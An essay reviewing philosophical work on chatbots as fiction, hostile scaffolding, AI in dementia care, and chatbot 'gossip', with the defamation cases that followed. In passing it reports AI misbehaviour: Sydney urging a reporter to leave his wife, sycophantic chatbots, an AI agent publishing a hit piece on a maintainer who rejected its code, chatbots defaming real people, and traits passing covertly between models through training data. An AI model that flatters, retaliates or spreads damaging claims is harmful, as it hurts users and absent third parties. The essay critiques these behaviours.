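Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, agree that the comparison with fiction is illuminating but deny that it resolves the ethical concerns about chatbots. Critics worry that users will become dependent, lose some autonomy or be open to exploitation. Pretence offers little protection against these harms, just as a man can know that a soap opera is made up and still neglect his family to watch it.

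This criticism largely doesn't apply to Krueger and Roberts, because they take no position on whether emotional attachment to chatbots is good. They even suggest that companies may owe a special duty of care to bereaved or isolated users. The criticism applies more directly to Krueger and Osler, who gave make-believe as a reason not to worry too much about people replacing the dead with chatbots.

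Roberts has since developed the view on his own in "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds" (2026). According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he begins with people who treat a chatbot's fluency as evidence that it has a mind. He asks how a digital system could have emotions, or sense the state of its own body, when these seem to depend on being a living creature. He argues that we can deny that chatbots have minds and still explain our conversations with them as a kind of fiction in which the character replies.

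The University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* adds that the theory explains why people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off. It quotes Roberts as saying that users know "little is at stake, morally speaking". But many Replika users did mind when their companions changed. Roberts could reply that they were upset for themselves and not for Replika. Most of their complaints fit that reading, though the worry about Lily Rose's future fits it less well.

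Roberts also warns that chatbot users, unlike Mary Poppins's audience, may accept false claims about the real world because a likeable character makes them, since a chatbot talks about the news as well as its imaginary feelings.

### When the friend works for someone else

Timms and Spurrett (2023), in *Hostile Scaffolding*, offer a way to criticise chatbots without settling what users believe about them. They define scaffolding as something outside a person that changes the mental demands of a task, including the task of managing one's emotions. Scaffolding is benign when it serves its user's interests, and hostile when it undermines them in a way that benefits someone else. A badly designed calendar that wastes its owner's time isn't hostile, because nobody gains from the waste. Their main example of hostile scaffolding is the electronic gambling machine. Spurrett, in *On Hostile and Oppressive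 Affective Technologies*, adds the cigarette, which manufacturers refined in ways that made it more harmful.

Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026) apply the idea to chatbots in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, published in *Minds and Machines* in March. They argue that chatbot friends make people dependent, weaken their social and moral skills and leave them less motivated to seek human company. Meanwhile, the companies that build the chatbots profit from widespread loneliness.

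A company might profit when lonely people keep talking to its product, but it is harder to establish whether users end up worse off, and the evidence is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people were told either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. But the participants hadn't sought out a companion, so the trial is weak evidence about people who are already attached to one.

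Stanford reports less reassuring results from five studies with 3,075 participants in total. In one, people spent three weeks talking to a sycophantic chatbot, which readily affirmed their views. By the end, they were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. This supports the worry about motivation, at least for chatbots that flatter. A company could build a franker chatbot, but most participants preferred the flattering version when they had a choice.

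Krueger can accept much of this. He and Osler had already warned that companies might profit from prolonging grief, and his collaborator Giovanna Colombetti has helped make harmful scaffolding a topic in the field. *Introduction: Scaffolding Bad* (Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton, 2025) opens a collection of papers on the subject.

His best reply to Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne is that their claim is too general. Timms and Spurrett themselves say that whether a scaffold is hostile depends on who uses it, for what task and with what interests, so the same chatbot might help a recent widower cope with being alone but keep a shy teenager from making friends.

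People can come to trust a Replika as much as a handbag and adapt to it just as closely, but they don't control it the way a woman controls what goes into her own bag. A company could change Lily Rose overnight. The danger therefore depends largely on who controls the chatbot and how its maker earns money. If a bereaved woman could buy a chatbot outright and keep it unchanged for as long as she wanted, its maker would have much less reason to prolong her grief.

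## What does Krueger think AI can do, and what harm does he expect from it?

Krueger's most hopeful writing about AI concerns people with dementia. He thinks AI could help them live at home for longer, and they may come to depend on it even more than a lonely Replika user does. In the same year, though, he and Lucy Osler warned that chatbots spread damaging gossip, sometimes about people who have never used one.

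### A home that adapts to its owner

*Home as mind* (2025), published in *Synthese* in February, is about "AI extenders". Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo coined the term for AI technologies that add to a person's mental abilities and can do part of the work on their own. Otto's notebook, by contrast, helps him only if he remembers to open it, which becomes harder as his Alzheimer's disease gets worse.

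In *Home as Mind*, a May 2025 blog post about the paper, Krueger describes AI built into rooms and furniture so thoroughly that residents stop noticing it. It would help keep them safe and comfortable, support their memory, moods and social lives, and adjust to each person's habits and values without being reprogrammed. If a widow with early dementia liked to cook, a simple safety device might cut off the stove whenever she left the kitchen. The kind of home Krueger describes could allow for her habit of leaving soup to simmer while she listens to the radio, and remind her only when she had forgotten it.

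Krueger argues that a home like this could be more closely and durably integrated with a person than a notebook, because it keeps adapting to her. But its independence makes it harder to see as part of her mind. A nurse who turns off the stove and knows the widow's habits isn't part of the widow's mind, however well they get on, and the more a home does by itself, the more it resembles the nurse. Krueger could reply that our brains also do a great deal without our noticing. The home would have practical benefits whether or not it is part of the widow's mind, since it would still keep her soup from burning.

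He connects that practical case with what the philosopher Matilda Carter calls "non-dominating" care. Carter holds that people with dementia can still form values and interests, which carers should respect as far as possible. A home that adapts its help to what someone wants might do this better than one that follows fixed rules. But sensors detect what people do, and dementia can make behaviour a poor guide to what they want. Suppose a retired baker gets up at three every morning and looks for his keys. A home that had adapted to his behaviour might turn on the lights and warm the kitchen. He might enjoy this, or it might make him more confused about whether he still has a job.

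Krueger worries about security, misinterpretation, bias, privacy, loss of autonomy and social isolation. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research*, which brings together earlier reviews, raises similar concerns and adds informed consent, impersonal care and overreliance. Consent seems especially difficult if the technology works best when nobody notices it. A woman with a failing memory may forget that she agreed to it, and she can't object to a sensor she doesn't know about. The technology could also increase isolation if a son stops phoning to ask whether his father has eaten because sensors in the house now track his meals.

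Krueger says that much, though not all, of the technology already exists. This is truer of the individual parts than of the whole system. Chang, Kramer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing systems mostly recognised and monitored what people were doing and could not adapt their help automatically. *Intelligent Home Care Environment for Dementia Care* describes their project's design, which reminds people with early dementia to eat and drink. The reminders escalate in three stages, and the software uses trial and error to find out what works for each person. This is a step towards what Krueger describes, but it covers only one daily routine. A home that also supports someone's moods and friendships does not yet exist, and there is no evidence that it would delay a move into care.

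### What makes it gossip?

In *AI Gossip*, Krueger and Osler (2025) argue that chatbots produce bullshit and that some of it is also gossip. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without regard for whether it is true. The false things chatbots say are usually called "hallucinations", but some philosophers prefer Frankfurt's term. Chatbots predict plausible text, so on this view they bullshit even when they get things right.

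They define gossip as a speaker telling a hearer something "juicy" about an absent person. The juiciness condition comes from Brian Robinson and Mark Alfano, who later co-wrote the paper on deathbots. Juicy information isn't common knowledge, and it suggests that the absent person has broken a norm. "Devika has had a bad cold for a few days" is not gossip, but "I hear Carmen is a nightmare to work with" is. Gossip can be true, and it often brings people closer because the hearer feels trusted with something private.

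Their main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the New York Times. In February 2023 he published an account of a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then severely restricted it. Friends and readers later began sending Roose screenshots of other chatbots being hostile about him. Google's Gemini said that his "focus on sensationalism" could overshadow deeper analysis. Meta's Llama 3 accused him of manipulating Sydney and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

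Krueger and Osler call it bot-to-user gossip when a chatbot says such things to a person. They acknowledge that a chatbot doesn't want to be anyone's confidant, but companies give it a chatty tone, a friendly voice and a memory of past conversations. The user can therefore feel that someone is confiding in her when nobody is, which may make her more likely to believe the gossip.

In bot-to-bot gossip, one chatbot's remarks reach another, for instance through training data. Krueger and Osler call this gossip "feral". People who gossip have a reason to stay plausible, because someone who claims that a mild-mannered colleague runs a drug cartel will soon lose her listeners' trust. Chatbots have no friendships to protect, so their stories could become more and more extreme without anybody noticing. This argument probably overstates how well people restrain themselves, since wild rumours about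 real people spread online without AI. It also leaves out the restraints that companies impose, such as Microsoft's treatment of Sydney.

People can also plant gossip for bots to spread, which Krueger and Osler call user-to-bot gossip. Their example is a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation investigation of influencers who posted inflammatory claims about Sikh separatists in Canada. Up to 1,000 suspected bots amplified the claims. Krueger and Osler write that this led to violent clashes outside Hindu temples and Sikh gurdwaras. But according to the headline of the report they cite, the bots pushed fake news "in wake of Hindu temple clashes", so at least some of the violence seems to have come first. The bots also seem to have amplified human propaganda, which is very different from a chatbot generating an opinion of Kevin Roose.

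### Harm to people who aren't in the conversation

Chatbot gossip harms the person it is about, whereas bad advice, such as telling someone to eat rocks, first harms the person who asked. Krueger and Osler call the harms of gossip "technosocial harms" because they are social and cross between online and offline life, as technosocial niches do. They include damage to reputation, blacklisting, shame and emotional distress. For example, an employer might ask a chatbot about a job applicant, read that she is difficult, and interview someone else. The applicant would never find out about the claim, so she could not deny it.

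This could easily happen, but Krueger and Osler don't give a case in which it has. Their housing example is SafeRent, a tenant-screening system that renters accused of discriminating against Black and Hispanic applicants, but it scored people rather than gossiping about them. They also cite a man who kept losing jobs and relationships because he had been briefly imprisoned as a juvenile, but the information was true, he had written about it himself, and people found it on Google. A third example, in which a Replika gossips about its own user and leaves her feeling betrayed, is imaginary.

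Krueger and Osler consider the objection that some of their cases are really slander, or just more bullshit. They reply that these categories blur in human life too, and that the word "gossip" should be judged by whether it is useful. They think it draws attention to a distinct group of harms and helps users recognise them. They also hope it will shift the blame from a mysterious glitch to the people who designed the system, as replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" did.

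The reply works better for some cases than for others. "Gossip" suits the remarks about Roose, which were insinuating and hard to disprove. It adds little to the case of the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery, because defamation law has long recognised that false statements of fact hurt people who aren't part of the conversation. The word does add an explanation of why users might believe a chatbot, namely that it talks to them like a friend.

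In its press release *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, the University of Exeter says in the headline that such gossip "will become more frequent", but Krueger and Osler wrote "might" in the paper. The subheading is about agentic AI and data protection, which the paper doesn't discuss.

### Do chatbots pass gossip to one another?

Krueger and Osler think bot-to-bot gossip may be the most dangerous kind, but they had the least evidence for it. They relied on Roose's second article, *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 2024), and on the view of some AI researchers that discussions of Sydney had probably entered other models' training data. As far as they know, no people were accusing Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney, so they argue that the chatbots' hostility toward him came from the bots themselves. The web developer Baldur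 Bjarnason concluded instead that the chatbots were repeating what people online already said about Roose.

A search of what people wrote about Roose in 2023 might show who is right. Even if Krueger and Osler are, their account leaves out a possibility. People wrote most of the coverage of Sydney, and a model trained on it could produce a hostile remark about Roose even if no other chatbot had made one first. Several chatbots would then have responded in similar ways to the same news without any gossip passing between them.

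Experiments show that something like this transmission is possible. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model told to be obsessed with cats continued some sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes came to favour cats too. A dislike of a reporter might spread in the same way, and nobody reading the data would see it. But Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models built on different base models, as Gemini and Llama are. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also disputes how general the effect is, tracing it to LoRA, a form of extra training that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

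False claims can also pass between AI systems by a much simpler route, web search. In January 2026 the Guardian found that ChatGPT was drawing on Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia launched by Elon Musk's company. According to Dataconomy, one answer used claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that the newspaper had already debunked. heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that ChatGPT reportedly failed to credit the source properly. This is close to what Krueger and Osler feared, since a false claim about a real person went from one AI system to another and then to users. But the claim passed through a public web page, which Evans could at least find and challenge.

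The following month an AI agent published its own attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used Python charting library and had rejected the agent's code. Willison (2026) reported that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh thought that a person who found the post would probably look into what had happened, but he wondered what another agent would make of it (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he then described finding invented quotations attributed to him in an Ars Technica news article about the affair. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them.

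This agent was not entirely feral. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, its anonymous operator later came forward and called it a social experiment, but had left it running for six days after the attack appeared. Krueger and Osler want people to take responsibility for what their systems say, and this operator could have stopped the agent.

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared random samples of 1,500 posts each from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, and PTT, a Taiwanese forum for people. Leaving out talk about human celebrities, 13.8% of the PTT posts and 2.3% of the Moltbook posts counted as gossip. Over half of the Moltbook sample was automated cryptocurrency traffic, and without it the Moltbook figure rose to 5.3%. Most of the agents' gossip was about other agents, and only 22% of it, or about eight posts, was about their own human operators.

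The agents were therefore less gossipy than people, and they rarely relied on bare rumour. When they criticised each other, they often quoted a document or a log. But they were much less likely than people to object to what they read. Someone challenged the original judgement in 65.1% of the human threads that had relevant replies, compared with 21.3% of the agents' threads. In 83.6% of cases where an agent had agreed with the judgement, no later reply disputed it.

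The lack of challenge supports Krueger and Osler's claim that gossip between bots goes unchecked, while the use of documents counts against the idea that it runs wild. Neither finding is very secure, because only 61 of the agents' threads had usable replies and the two forums differ in language, age and topics. Hua and colleagues also didn't test whether stories reached another model's training data or became more extreme as they spread.

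Gossip between agents can even be useful. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a system that gives self-interested agents a reason to cooperate by having them exchange judgements about each other. Human gossip often has the same effect, since people behave better when they know others will talk.

### What the courts made of it

Krueger and Osler cite the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host who sued OpenAI in 2023, as an example of real damage. ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters lost on 19 May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the lawsuit as apparently the first of its kind.

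Goldman (2025) explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court rejected the claim on three grounds: Riehl hadn't believed the accusation, Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. The case is therefore a poor example of a ruined reputation. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, found the story suspicious and established within 90 minutes that it was false. He was the kind of sceptical listener who, according to Krueger and Osler, keeps human gossip in check.

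Later cases have gone better for complainants. In 2026 a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had made about two publishers. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they included connections that weren't in any of the linked pages. Google said it would appeal. The ruling holds Google responsible, as Krueger and Osler would want, but doesn't rely on the concept of gossip.

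In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a suit over Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, which he says falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck also accuses Google of deliberately building in a bias against him, based on what the chatbot told him. The judge declined to dismiss this theory at such an early stage. If chatbots bullshit, there is reason to doubt the theory, because a chatbot's account of its own programming may be as unreliable as its account of Starbuck.

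Another plaintiff, James Keene, alleges that Google's AI Overviews were still making false claims about him in late September 2026, long after he complained. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) says the Overviews described him as serving a life sentence. No court has yet decided whether his allegations or Starbuck's are true, but if Keene is right, people may struggle to stop a chatbot's false claims about them even when they know what those claims are.

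### Consciousness, general intelligence and hype

In the blog post about dementia care, Krueger called artificial consciousness "very unlikely" and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) "also unlikely, despite what Sam Altman and other techbros keep insisting". He complained of "AI fatigue" but said AI could do impressive things. In *AI Gossip*, he and Osler firmly said that chatbots aren't conscious. They noted predictions that general intelligence was close, and that companies stood to make money from those predictions, but said they didn't need to settle the question.

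His doubt about general intelligence has become harder to defend since then. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so 2.5% of the time. That figure is more than a year old, and agents have become much more capable since.

This is a good reason to be less confident than Krueger was. It doesn't prove him wrong, because an agent could do freelance projects well and still fall short of people at many other kinds of mental work.

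Progress of this kind provides very little evidence about consciousness. A client can decide whether a design or a piece of code is good enough without knowing whether its maker felt anything. To infer experience from the quality of the work, we would need a theory on which work of that quality requires experience. Some philosophers think the right kind of information processing would be enough for consciousness, but they would have to examine how the model works, which can't be learned from a score. Others think consciousness depends on having a living body, which freelance projects don't test.

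Krueger doesn't give an argument of that second sort in the blog post, despite his long interest in the body. He and Osler say in *AI Gossip* that connecting chatbots to cameras and microphones would make them more powerful without making them conscious. If so, a body must contribute more than information, but they don't say what else it contributes.

Other thinkers disagree widely about AI consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* records that David Chalmers, who invented Otto with Andy Clark, put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25% in 2023. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. In *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider agrees with Krueger about chatbots, whose fluency she thinks is no evidence of experience, but she believes some other AI systems are more serious candidates.

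In an interview with Thought Economics, the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland argues that we don't know whether AI could be conscious, or yet how to find out. If he is right, Krueger's "very unlikely" is too confident, and so is Hinton's opposite view. Krueger could make the weaker claim that nothing chatbots have done so far gives us good reason to think they are conscious. That claim is enough for his arguments about gossip and make-believe.
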